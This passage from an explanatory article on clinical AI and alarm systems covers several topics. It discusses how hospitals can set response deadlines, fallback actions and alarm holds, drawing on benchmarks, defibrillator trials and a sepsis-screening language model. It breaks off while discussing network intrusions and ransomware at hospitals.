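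The error also doesn't always change which product a buyer should pick. In a comparison of four Anthropic models, the researchers used each method to choose a configuration for 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and the choices differed in only four. The deadline mattered far more. Claude Opus 5.5's answers gained 0.454 on average, but within 2.1 seconds it delivered only 0.047, compared with 0.284 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in fast mode. Within ten seconds, Opus delivered 0.439 and Sonnet 0.307. A hospital should therefore ask vendors for results at its own deadline.

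### Keeping an answer ready

The simplest way to avoid an empty screen at the deadline is to request a fast answer and a thinking answer together. The software uses the thinking answer if it arrives in time, the fast one if it doesn't, and the fallback if neither does. *Late but Valuable* tested this rule on recorded answers and found a gain of 0.0077 per decision over the better single mode, averaged across five deadlines. All of the gain came at the shorter deadlines, where thinking was often late. The rule cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. In a live test on 600 new decisions, the gain was 0.0125, but the margin of error just included zero.

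That is a small benefit for nearly double the price, though the price was a fraction of a cent. For a hospital, the average benefit matters less than the benefit on bad nights, when most thinking answers arrive late and there would be no answer at all without a fast one.

The two processes can also share their work. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three video games that keep moving while the agent thinks. If the agent has no move ready, the game applies a default one. A reactive agent, which answers within each step, scored 0.89 out of 1 on easy levels and 0.15 on hard ones. A planning agent, which may think across several steps, scored 0.92 with plenty of time. With little time it scored 0.05, because it was carrying out plans for a situation that no longer existed.

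The paper's own design, AgileThinker, runs a planning process and a reactive process at once. The planner reasons continuously, and near the end of each step the reactive process reads the latest state of the game and whatever the planner has written so far. AgileThinker scored 0.50 on the hard levels and 0.58 under the tightest time limit, far above either agent alone. In a hospital, a planner could work through possible diagnoses while a reactive process checked each new set of vital signs against the planner's unfinished reasoning.

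The reactive process needs enough time to finish. Wen and colleagues got the best results when its allowance roughly matched the longest answers it naturally produced, and poor results when they cut the allowance short. AgileThinker also has to read the planner's reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not provide, so the main tests used DeepSeek models. In the test with an actual clock, each step lasted six minutes, which is long for "real time".

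Another approach is to train the model under time pressure. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Frogger and Snake, with each game advancing after a set number of tokens. They ran the games slowly at first, then sped them up, and showed the model each new state while it was still reasoning. The table gives results at the fastest speed on a version of Frogger that the model had not practiced.

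| How the model trained | Won | Lost by a wrong move | Lost by not moving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed token limit per move | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Game gradually speeds up | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The last two columns are useful for sorting a clinical agent's failures. A hospital that only tightens the token limit may turn late answers into wrong ones, which would improve punctuality without helping patients. At the slowest speed, though, the fixed limit did slightly better than the gradual training, winning 97.2% of games compared with 94.6%. Special training may not be worthwhile if the deadline is loose.

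Schneider and colleagues report an average reward of 83% for their method and 18% for AgileThinker on unpracticed tasks across both games and all speeds. They built AgileThinker on a four-billion-parameter model, much smaller than the ones it was designed for, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of training. Their method also needs an environment whose speed the trainer can control.

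An agent can also start reasoning before the question arrives. While a patient was typing, Wang and colleagues' models guessed several likely replies and reasoned about each. When the real reply came, the system picked the closest guess and kept the prepared reasoning up to the first word that no longer fitted. With one Qwen model, this cut the wait by 52% in a guessing game with predictable yes-or-no answers, but by only 24% in open-ended requests for help.

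An agent can prepare for a laboratory result before it arrives. While a woman with an aching jaw waits for the result of a blood test for heart damage, the agent can work out what it would advise if the result is normal, borderline or high. Having all three answers ready makes the deadline easy to meet, but the agent should still check that nothing else about her has changed in the meantime.

### Speed helps only if judgment survives

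A hospital short of time might instead turn thinking off. Whether that helps depends on how much accuracy the model loses. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measures the effects of delay and lost accuracy on one scale. It has eight synthetic scenarios, such as a support call in which the recorder must pause while a customer reads out card details. Each decision stays in force until the next one replaces it, and the score is the share of time that the current decision is correct.

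Delay counts as error if we measure the share of time an agent's current answer is wrong. An agent that is always right but takes a minute to answer is wrong for a minute each time the right decision changes. If that happens six times an hour, the agent is wrong 10% of the time.

| System | Typical response | Accuracy ignoring time | Correct decision in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.2 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |
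| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 1.4 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 2.1 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 2.4 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 2.4 s | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 1.3 s | 43.5% | 30.9% |

Astra was almost never wrong about the situation it had read, but the decision in force was correct only half the time because the situation had since changed. Turning reasoning off helped Terra, which stayed fairly accurate, but badly hurt Luna, whose accuracy fell by half. Jev, which scores options without writing text, did best only because it was fast, and it was wrong about more than a third of the situations.

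This ranking averages scores over fast-changing scenarios, which update every half second to every eight seconds. In the eight-second scenarios, Astra did best, with 87.5%. The right triage level usually changes over minutes, so a clinical agent is closer to the slow end, where accuracy matters more. The benchmark also weights every second of error equally.

Lin and Wang also combined recorded answers so that a slow model corrected a fast one. The best pair had a correct decision in place 69.5% of the time, more than any single system. But a slow answer may be based on an older situation than the fast answer it replaces. With updates every second, letting Terra's late corrections overwrite Jev's newer answers cut the score from 56.7% to 49.4%. They prevented this loss by accepting a correction only if its evidence was at least as recent as that behind the answer it would replace.

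A hospital can apply the same rule to an answer that misses its deadline. The answer may still be worth reading, and discarding it would lose the benefit of the cases where thinking helped most. The software can show it to a clinician, marked with the time of the evidence behind it, but should not act on it automatically or let it replace a newer decision.

### Choosing the fallback

Regulators already expect something similar from machines that treat patients automatically. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers devices such as ventilators that adjust a patient's oxygen and pumps that adjust insulin. According to RegDesk, a regulatory information site, it defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. A language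 model that is still reasoning hasn't detected a fault, so a hospital has to define missing the deadline as one. The guidance is nonbinding and gives no specific advice on machine learning.

When time runs out, the usual options are to escalate to a clinician, keep the current treatment, or take a step that staff can reverse. Doing nothing also belongs on the list because it has consequences. If an agent that advises on sepsis gives no answer, the patient goes without antibiotics until it does. Staff may not know that the system has made a choice. They can mistake a blank screen for an all-clear, especially if they have come to trust the software, a tendency that the FDA guidance lists among the hazards of automation. The screen should show that the agent has not answered.

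Suppose the agent misses its deadline for the woman with the aching jaw. The department could leave her in the waiting room, send her straight to a doctor, or record an electrocardiogram, a quick tracing of the heart's electrical activity that leaves the other two options open. Assume that leaving a patient with an emergency in the waiting room does 100 units of harm, and that sending a patient to a doctor unnecessarily does 2 units by delaying others. Assume also that the tracing does half a unit of harm, also by delaying others, and catches 70% of emergencies. The best choice then depends on what proportion of patients with late answers have an emergency.

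| Share with an emergency | Leave in the waiting room | Record a tracing | Send to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0.1** | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | **0.8** | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 3.5 | **1.8** |

With these assumptions, the tracing becomes the best choice above about 0.7%, and escalation above about 4.7%. A hospital would use its own numbers, but it would need to calculate the share from patients whose answers were late, not from all patients, because the two shares can differ greatly. In the main replay of *Late but Valuable*, 8% of the on-time thinking answers were acceptances, compared with 28% of the late ones, so the fallback of rejecting every sample was wrong more often for late answers than you would expect from the overall figures.

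A bad fallback can outweigh any difference between modes. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if the system accepted the sample whenever an answer was late, thinking's disadvantage at 2.1 seconds grew from 0.025 to 0.222. A vendor's test with one fallback is therefore a poor guide to how the system would perform in a hospital that uses another. Multiplying the averages also understated thinking's advantage at four and six seconds.

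Keeping the current treatment suits a patient who is stable on it, but it is dangerous when the agent is consulted because something has begun to change. In the Gym's version of Snake, the default move is to carry on in the same direction, which is harmless until there is a wall ahead. Continuing an insulin infusion while the patient's blood sugar is falling is dangerous in the same way.

Reversible steps need their own time limit. Pausing insulin for a few minutes guards against low blood sugar, but leaving it off for hours can be life-threatening for someone with type 1 diabetes. The fallback should specify who takes over and by when. If nobody takes over by then, the system needs a second action, such as calling a named doctor.

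### When everyone asks at once

Escalation works only if someone is free, and agents are most likely to be late when the whole hospital is busy. *Late but Valuable* measured the effect of load on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, running on a single graphics processor with a 45-second deadline. When 8 requests arrived together, 79.2% of answers produced with thinking were usable and on time, compared with 1.4% when 56 arrived together.

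| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a thinking answer | 39 s | 87 s |
| Writing speed of each answer | 36 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s |
| Output of the whole server | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |
| Thinking answers usable and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Fast answers usable and on time | 100% | 100% |

The extra load added 48 seconds to each thinking answer. Slower writing accounted for 40 of those seconds, and a longer wait for the first word accounted for most of the rest. Fast answers were only seven tokens long, so the load delayed them less. They arrived after 14 seconds on average instead of 3.

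If escalation were the fallback, a burst like that would send about 55 cases to clinicians within the same minute. This would happen when the department was full, which makes each unnecessary escalation more harmful. If that harm rose from 2 units to 10 in the example above, escalating to a doctor would be the best choice only if at least about 24% of the late patients had an emergency. A hospital may therefore need one fallback for quiet hours and another for busy ones.

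The laboratory requests all arrived at the same instant, which is a harsher test than ordinary traffic. In a separate test with thinking turned off, up to 56 simulated laboratories working at their natural pace did not use the processor's full capacity. But hospitals also create bursts of requests, for instance when software rescores every inpatient on the hour, and those jobs can be spread out without any drawback.

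Software can also skip reasoning that won't finish in time. By the earlier formula for response time, an answer without tool calls can meet a deadline of *s* seconds only if its length in tokens is at most roughly *r*(*s* − φ), where *r* is the writing speed and φ is the time to the first token. For the woman with the aching jaw, a 60-second deadline allows about 3,500 tokens at 60 tokens per second, slightly fewer than her full answer needs. If load halves the speed, the limit drops to about 1,760 tokens, and the software should request a shorter answer or go straight to fast mode. The limit is only a rough guide. At the higher load in the laboratory test, 11% of thinking answers should have been on time by this formula, but only 1.4% were.

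### Testing for late answers

In the laboratory test with eight requests, answers that used thinking took 39 seconds on average, but a fifth of them missed the 45-second deadline. A hospital can time the agent's slowest answers by replaying old records through it at the heaviest load the hospital expects.

The records should include many difficult cases, because those take longest. In the four-model comparison, Opus typically took 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones, but only 2.5% of decisions in an ordinary sample were hard. A test on typical cases would therefore include few of the decisions that keep patients waiting longest.

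A clean result means less than it seems to. If the true share of late answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the largest *p* that remains plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials with no late answers, the true rate of late answers could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers is late, the hospital needs about 3,000 trials with no late answers. If one answer is late, it needs about 4,700 trials in total.

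The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 requests on one evening are not. A slow server delays every request, so an evening without trouble is closer to one observation than to 3,000. The load study therefore based its main test on 12 separate runs of the server rather than on individual answers. Twelve busy nights without a late answer would only rule out late answers on more than about 22% of nights. The hospital should spread its trials over many days and start again when the vendor changes the model.

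Finally, someone should disconnect the model during a drill and time how long the fallback takes to start and how long a staff member takes to notice.

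## Holding an alarm to check it

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a preset limit. Most of these alarms need no response. Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, report that 72% to 99% are either technically false, as when a sensor slips, or correct but clinically irrelevant, as when the oxygen level dips for a few seconds and recovers.

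Software that detects a possible emergency can sound the alarm at once, hold it while it collects more signal, or start with a quiet notice and upgrade it if the problem lasts. An immediate alarm brings help soonest, but the false ones add to alert fatigue. A hold prevents many false alarms but makes every patient with a real emergency wait. A quiet notice lets a nurse who is free check the patient early, though a busy nurse may miss it.

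Manufacturers mostly favor sounding an alarm immediately. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016) reports that they tune monitors to be extremely sensitive, and that up to 95% of the resulting alarms are false. The American standard for cardiac monitors also leaves little time to hold an alarm. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) explains that the alarm must sound within 10 seconds of the start of the event.

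Suppose a hold silences a share *s* of the false alarms and, by mistake, a share *m* of the real ones. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *a* the harm from one false alarm, *M* the harm from missing a real one, and *D* the harm from sounding a real one late. The hold does more good than harm when

$$(1-p)\,s\,a > p\,[\,m\,M + (1-m)\,D\,]$$

Holding an alarm to check it makes sense when that type of alarm is usually false and a real case can safely wait. But some of the alarms that are most often false are also the most urgent when they are real.

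### Dips that end before anyone arrives

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It produces many brief alarms because movement disturbs the reading and a patient whose level hovers near the limit crosses it repeatedly. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, simulated alarms on 44,900 hours of recordings from 962 patients. With a limit of 90% and a delay of 15 seconds, 70.7% of the alarms came from dips that lasted less than a minute, so a nurse who took a minute to reach the bed would usually have found a normal reading.

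Lowering the limit to 88% and lengthening the delay to 25 seconds cut the alarms by 62%. Because both settings changed, that figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the delay. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023) used the alarms of 562 patients in Helsinki to estimate each effect separately.

| Change to the monitor | Fewer low-oxygen alarms | Fewer low-blood-pressure alarms |
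|---|---|---|
| Lower limit (oxygen 88% instead of 90%, pressure 75 mmHg instead of 80) | 30% | 68% |
| 10 seconds more delay | 42% | 11% |
| Both | 55% | 72% |

These are upper limits, since the researchers could not tell how every alarm would have developed under the new settings. The monitors already averaged oxygen readings over 12 seconds and waited another 5 before sounding, so the extra 10 seconds would add to that delay. The columns probably differ because an oximeter reads continuously, while a blood pressure cuff takes one measurement at a time, so waiting 10 seconds rarely brings a new one.

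The low-oxygen alarms lasted 27 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 54 seconds, so many were very short and a few went on for minutes. In such a mix, a dip that has already lasted ten seconds is more likely than a new one to last another ten. A simple timer can therefore separate serious dips from trivial ones to some extent, without analyzing the signal.

Other patient groups show the same effect. Lansdowne and colleagues cite a study of patients recovering from surgery in which lowering the limit from 90% to 88% cut alarms by 45%, and adding a 15-second delay brought the total cut to 70%. The delay therefore removed 45% of the alarms that remained after the limit was lowered. Herrick, Passarella and colleagues (2022), in *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry*, studied 20 infants with chronic lung disease who slept with a monitor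 at home. At the usual limit of 90% with no delay, the median infant would have set off 23.1 alarms in eight hours. Longer delays meant fewer alarms at each of the three limits they tried. With a limit of 80% and a 15-second delay, the median fell below one.

Lengthening the delay for every patient is a crude remedy, because a few patients cause most of the alarms. In the intensive care recordings, 10% of patients accounted for 57.4% of the overall alarm rate, with a median of 4.6 alarms an hour each. A hospital could lengthen the delay for those patients and leave it short for the rest. It would have to keep reviewing which patients get the longer delay, because few patients had high alarm rates throughout their stay.

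All these results come from applying new settings to old recordings, so they measure alarms but not injuries. Lansdowne and colleagues warn that looser settings bring diminishing returns and could slow the response to a dangerous fall in oxygen.

### Thirty more seconds of heartbeat

Abnormal heart rhythms, or arrhythmias, are a harder case because some kill within minutes. In 2015 the online medical recordings archive PhysioNet and the conference Computing in Cardiology ran a public contest to reduce false arrhythmia alarms. The contest data were 1,250 alarms from four hospitals and three makes of monitor (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015, *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*). At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and the organizers kept only those on which a two-thirds majority agreed.

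The 38 teams wrote programs that used the heart's electrical signal, together with pulse or blood pressure signals, to classify each alarm as real or false. In the real-time event, programs received data from only the five minutes before the alarm. In the other event, they also received data from the 30 seconds after it. The score penalized silencing a real alarm five times as heavily as letting a false one through.

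The winner of the real-time event silenced 88% of false alarms and 8% of real ones. The winner of the other event, which allowed 30 more seconds of signal, silenced 80% of false alarms and 1% of real ones. These figures come from two different teams, although Johnson and colleagues present them as one algorithm improving when it had more time. The next table gives both teams' results in both events, converted to 1,000 alarms of which 600 are false.

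| Team and signal | False alarms silenced | Real alarms silenced | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Plešinger's team, real time | 528 | 32 | 84% |
| Plešinger's team, 30 seconds more | 528 | 20 | 84% |
| Fallet's team, real time | 462 | 24 | 73% |
| Fallet's team, 30 seconds more | 480 | 4 | 77% |

Comparing results within each team is a fairer test of the extra half minute than comparing the two winners. With the extra signal, Fallet's program kept 20 more real alarms and silenced 18 more false ones. In a comparison of the two winners, the extra signal seems to save 28 real alarms but let through 48 more false ones.

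Most other teams gained less. Of the nine leading entries, three silenced fewer real alarms with the extra signal, three silenced the same share, and three silenced more. On average, the share of real alarms that still sounded rose from 91.4% to 92.2%, and the share of false alarms silenced rose from 82.6% to 84.7%.

The 1% figure is also uncertain. The 30-second event used half of the 500 test records, so it probably included about 80 real alarms, and 1% of 80 is about one alarm. By the arithmetic used earlier for late answers, one miss in 80 is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6%, about the same as Fallet's program had without the extra signal.

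Where waiting helped, the gain came from new heartbeats, not from extra computing time. Better analysis of the existing signal also helped. In real time, the organizers' three sample programs silenced between 14% and 36% of true alarms, while the winner silenced 8%. A vote among the 13 best entries silenced 6% of true alarms and 90% of false ones without any wait, although the organizers chose the number 13 after seeing the test results. A hospital should therefore look for a better algorithm before it accepts a longer hold.

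Whether a hold is acceptable depends on the type of alarm. The table combines the contest's training and test records.

| Alarm | What sets it off | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation or flutter | Chaotic or rapid waves for 4 seconds | 98 | 88% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 4 seconds | 222 | 86% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Five or more beats in a row from the lower chambers, faster than 100 a minute | 564 | 76% |
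| Extreme bradycardia | Fewer than 40 beats a minute | 154 | 54% |
| Extreme tachycardia | More than 140 beats a minute | 212 | 6% |

Holding an extreme tachycardia alarm gains almost nothing, because nearly all of these alarms are real. Fibrillation alarms are usually false, but a real one means that the heart has stopped pumping. Of 1,000 fibrillation alarms, about 120 would be real. If survival falls by 3 percentage points for each minute without a shock or chest compressions, as in the earlier estimate, holding all 1,000 for 30 seconds would lead to about two more deaths and might silence 700 false alarms. Few hospitals would accept that, but they could use a quiet notice to send a nurse to the bed at once while the software keeps checking.

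Holding an alarm to check it could help most with ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Almost half of the alarms were for this rhythm, and three-quarters of those were false. Many real episodes stop by themselves. These alarms were also the hardest for the best programs to classify. Clifford and colleagues suggested that their results might prompt a review of the rules on how late an alarm may sound.

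### Defibrillators that wait before they treat

Implanted defibrillators provide the best evidence that an autonomous device can be safer when it waits. These devices monitor the heart continuously and treat dangerous rhythms without human approval. They can deliver a shock or try antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of small electrical pulses that may end a fast rhythm painlessly. The first one, implanted in 1980, had no adjustable settings (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*). Doctors now choose how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts.

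An implanted defibrillator that acts too readily may shock a patient for a harmless rhythm or for electrical noise from a broken wire. This happened to 13% to 17% of patients in two large early trials. Fleeman and Aleong (2019), in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, cite a study in which a single inappropriate shock was associated with a 60% higher risk of death, and five shocks with a 270% higher risk. The shocks may not have caused those deaths. In another study, repeated shocks set off by atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, were associated with higher mortality, but shocks from faulty wires were not, which suggests that the underlying heart disease raised the risk.

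Randomized trials avoid this problem. MADIT-RIT compared conventional settings with two alternatives that are easy to confuse.

In the high-rate group, the device ignored any rhythm slower than 200 beats a minute. Inappropriate treatment fell by 79% (hazard ratio 0.21), and deaths from any cause fell by 55% (hazard ratio 0.45). This is the trial's most quoted result, but it is weak evidence about pausing because the group differed mainly in its threshold. A device with a higher threshold leaves slower rhythms untreated however long they last.

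In the delayed-therapy group, the device also treated the slower rhythms, but waited first. Ursaru, Costache and colleagues (2022), who used the same settings for their own patients, list the delays in *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*.

| Heart rate | Wait before treatment |
|---|---|
| 170–199 beats a minute | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 beats a minute | 12 seconds |
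| 250 beats a minute or more | 2.5 seconds |

These delays also led to far fewer inappropriate treatments. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) describes a later analysis of the trial that explains why. Many arrhythmias ended during the longer wait, and the device still treated those that persisted. Neither fainting nor deaths increased. The delayed group's results are therefore good evidence that waiting was safe for these patients, but weaker evidence that it saved lives.

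ADVANCE III tested a longer delay before an implanted defibrillator treats a fast heart rhythm. The standard setting waited until 18 of the last 24 beats were too fast, and the longer one waited for 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, those counts take at least 5.4 and 9 seconds. The longer setting, which adds about 3.6 seconds at that rate, reduced the total number of treatments by 37%. It also reduced inappropriate shocks, and patients did not faint more often.

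An earlier study, PREPARE, combined a longer detection time with other cautious settings. In the first year, 9% of its patients had a shock, compared with 17% under the older approach. Fleeman and Aleong also cite a meta-analysis of 16 trials published between 2002 and 2015, in which 6.4% of patients a year received an inappropriate shock and the rate declined over time. Settings that wait longer before a shock may explain part of that decline, but devices also got better at distinguishing heart rhythms.

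Wearable defibrillators add a check with almost no downside. The device, worn as a vest, warns the patient before it delivers a shock, and a patient who is awake can press a button to stop it. In a European registry of 781 patients, 22 people stopped 47 impending shocks. Recordings showed that 24 of those episodes, in 12 patients, were sustained ventricular tachycardia. The rest came from the heart's upper chambers. Pressing the button is strong evidence that enough blood is reaching the brain. If nobody presses it, the device delivers the shock, which is the right fallback for someone who has collapsed.

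Waiting is dangerous when the rhythm has already stopped the circulation. The delayed-therapy settings therefore shorten the wait as the heart rate rises, to 2.5 seconds for the fastest rhythms. But heart rate is an imperfect guide. One patient may tolerate 190 beats a minute for an hour, while another with a weaker heart faints within seconds. Devices can also withhold treatment because a rhythm looks harmless, and Fleeman and Aleong warn that doctors who use this feature more aggressively run a greater risk of leaving a dangerous rhythm untreated.

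A clinical AI agent can use the sliding scale of delays, but it doesn't automatically get the benefit. The defibrillator measures every beat while it waits and can cancel the treatment if the rhythm recovers. An agent that reasons for 60 seconds gets the same protection only if it checks the latest readings before it acts.

### A language model for the doubtful cases

Sepsis develops more slowly, which leaves time for a check that reads text. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe one they built for two emergency departments in San Diego. Their system, COMPOSER-LLM, has two stages. In the first, a fast model called COMPOSER uses vital signs, laboratory results and medical history to score each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. It updates the score every hour, and the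 score determines what happens next.

- Above 0.75, the system alerts a nurse immediately.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model checks the patient's notes first.
- Below 0.5, nothing happens.

The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, looks for about 50 signs and test results, such as fever, low urine output or a positive influenza test, but does not diagnose the patient. For each one, it reads the five most relevant passages in the notes and answers three times, and the majority answer counts. A statistical formula then ranks severe sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it, including heart failure, a blood clot in the lung and alcohol withdrawal, by how well they fit the findings. The alert goes out if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

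| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 |
| False alarms per day in a 20-bed unit | 18 | 4 |

For every 1,000 patients with sepsis, the two-stage system would detect 721 instead of 729, while the number of patients with false alarms would fall from about 2,500 to 640. About 230 fewer patients would have a false alarm for each additional missed case, and the eight-patient difference in detection may be due to chance. In a six-week test on 754 new patients, adding the language model raised positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2% and left sensitivity unchanged at 70.8%.

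The real improvement is probably smaller, because the scoring favored the new system. For patients with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions. For patients without it, an alert counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first, so the study did not count false alarms in which it ranked second to fifth. A hospital that installed the system could therefore expect more than four false alarms a day from patients like those in the study.

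The choice of patients also affects the figures. Shashikumar and colleagues included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at least once. This leaves out anyone with sepsis whose score stayed lower, so the system's sensitivity among all patients with sepsis must be lower than 72%. But a typical unit also has many low-risk patients who would rarely set off an alarm, which would lower the daily number.

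Some of the false alarms may have been useful. Two physicians from the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Those patients might have benefited from a doctor's attention even though they did not have sepsis.

The results depended heavily on how the system used the language model. When the researchers asked Mixtral directly whether the patient had sepsis, sensitivity fell to 34.4% and positive predictive value was 35.1%. When the system looked for signs of sepsis but not of other conditions, sensitivity was 72.1% but positive predictive value was only 31.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing sepsis with other explanations. Mixtral is an old model, and a current one might do much better when asked directly, but a hospital would have to test that.

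The language model's speed hardly mattered. Checking fifty signs with three answers each takes about 150 short requests. If each took two seconds and they ran one after another, the check would last five minutes. New data arrived only once an hour, so a change in the patient's condition took half an hour on average to reach the system. Scoring patients every 30 minutes would shorten that delay by 15 minutes, three times as much as eliminating the check. The check also ran only about ten times a day, because most patients never needed it.

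The wait for notes could be longer. In the original design, the language model could not start until a doctor's note or an imaging report was available, so a patient with a score of 0.6 might wait for someone to finish writing one. In the live test, the system ran on unfinished notes and remained accurate. A hospital that copies this design needs a separate deadline for the wait for notes and a fallback action if they don't arrive in time.

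The second stage has not yet been shown to benefit patients. Nurses never saw the alerts during the live test. An earlier study linked COMPOSER alone to a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis in the same departments, but it was a quality improvement project, not a randomized trial.

### Raising concern in steps

A newer design replaces the single alarm with a level of concern that staff can watch rise. Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, describe an agent for surgical wards that reviews each patient every hour and converts the readings into a number between 0 and 1. At 0.4 it recommends closer observation, and at 0.6 it calls for help. The decision comes from a fixed formula, and the language model only writes the note that goes with it.

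They compared three ways of calculating the level of concern. An agent without memory uses only the current readings. Simple smoothing gives the latest readings a weight of 30% and the previous level of concern 70%. Their own method uses a larger weight and adds momentum, so that concern that has begun to rise keeps rising. The levels of concern below, calculated from their formulas, show how much delay each method introduces when a stable patient's blood pressure, oxygen, breathing rate and temperature all become abnormal in the same hour and stay that way.

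| Hourly reading | No memory | Simple smoothing | Smoothing with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 (call for help) | 0.24 | 0.51 (observe closely) |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.41 (observe closely) | 0.77 (call for help) |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.61 (call for help) | 0.80 |

Smoothing the readings has the same effect as holding the alarm. For this patient, the agent with simple smoothing calls for help three hours late, which would be dangerous. The agent with momentum calls only one hour late and recommends close observation from the start. If a false reading lasted only an hour, the agent without memory would call for help, but the other two would not. With readings every minute, the same formulas would delay the call by minutes instead of hours.

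The evidence for this agent is thin. Subaharan and colleagues tested it on invented patients whose readings came from another language model, and they did not ask any nurses to use it. They intended their formula to make concern rise quickly and fall slowly, but it applies the faster setting whenever any of its three measures drops. One of these is urgency, which drops when the patient improves, so concern can fall as fast as it rises.

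Subaharan and colleagues cite randomized trials of continuous wireless monitoring after surgery, which showed that hospitals could run such systems but were inconclusive about whether patients did better. They also cite surgical wards where staff took a median of more than 100 minutes to acknowledge an alert. On a ward like that, a 30-second hold would lengthen the wait by half a percent. If the hold reduced false alarms and nurses responded even one minute sooner as a result, the total wait would be shorter.

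## Responding to an intrusion on a hospital network

A hospital can also use an AI agent to look for intruders on its network. Suppose the agent finds an unfamiliar program on a server, and the program is trying to reach other machines. An intruder may have installed it, or a supplier may have sent an update without telling anyone. The agent can disconnect the server at once or investigate first. Either choice could harm patients. An intruder could reach the record system while the agent investigates. A needless disconnection can stop monitors from reporting to the nurses' station, or keep a blood result from the doctor who ordered it.

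### How fast intruders spread

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the period between first access and the move to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intrusions in 2025 had an average breakout time of 29 minutes, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It calls this average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, so it has an interest in alarming figures. But even if intruders took twice as long, an investigation that waits for someone to wake up and log in would often finish too late.

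Attackers have since begun to use AI agents more. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on November 24, 2026, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. These attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploit no new kinds of weakness. Established precautions therefore still work, but hospitals that neglect them have less time to recover from a mistake.

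The rise is recent. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts were not yet seeing exploitation increase along with the number of newly found flaws. CrowdStrike's averages stop at the end of 2025, so they may understate how fast intruders move now.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware locks an organization out of its systems until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay investigated whether patients die as a result. They linked 74 attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to the records of Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. They focused on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because the hospital could not have selected them in response to the attack. People still in the hospital on a given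 day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers measured the same difference at hospitals not under attack and subtracted it.

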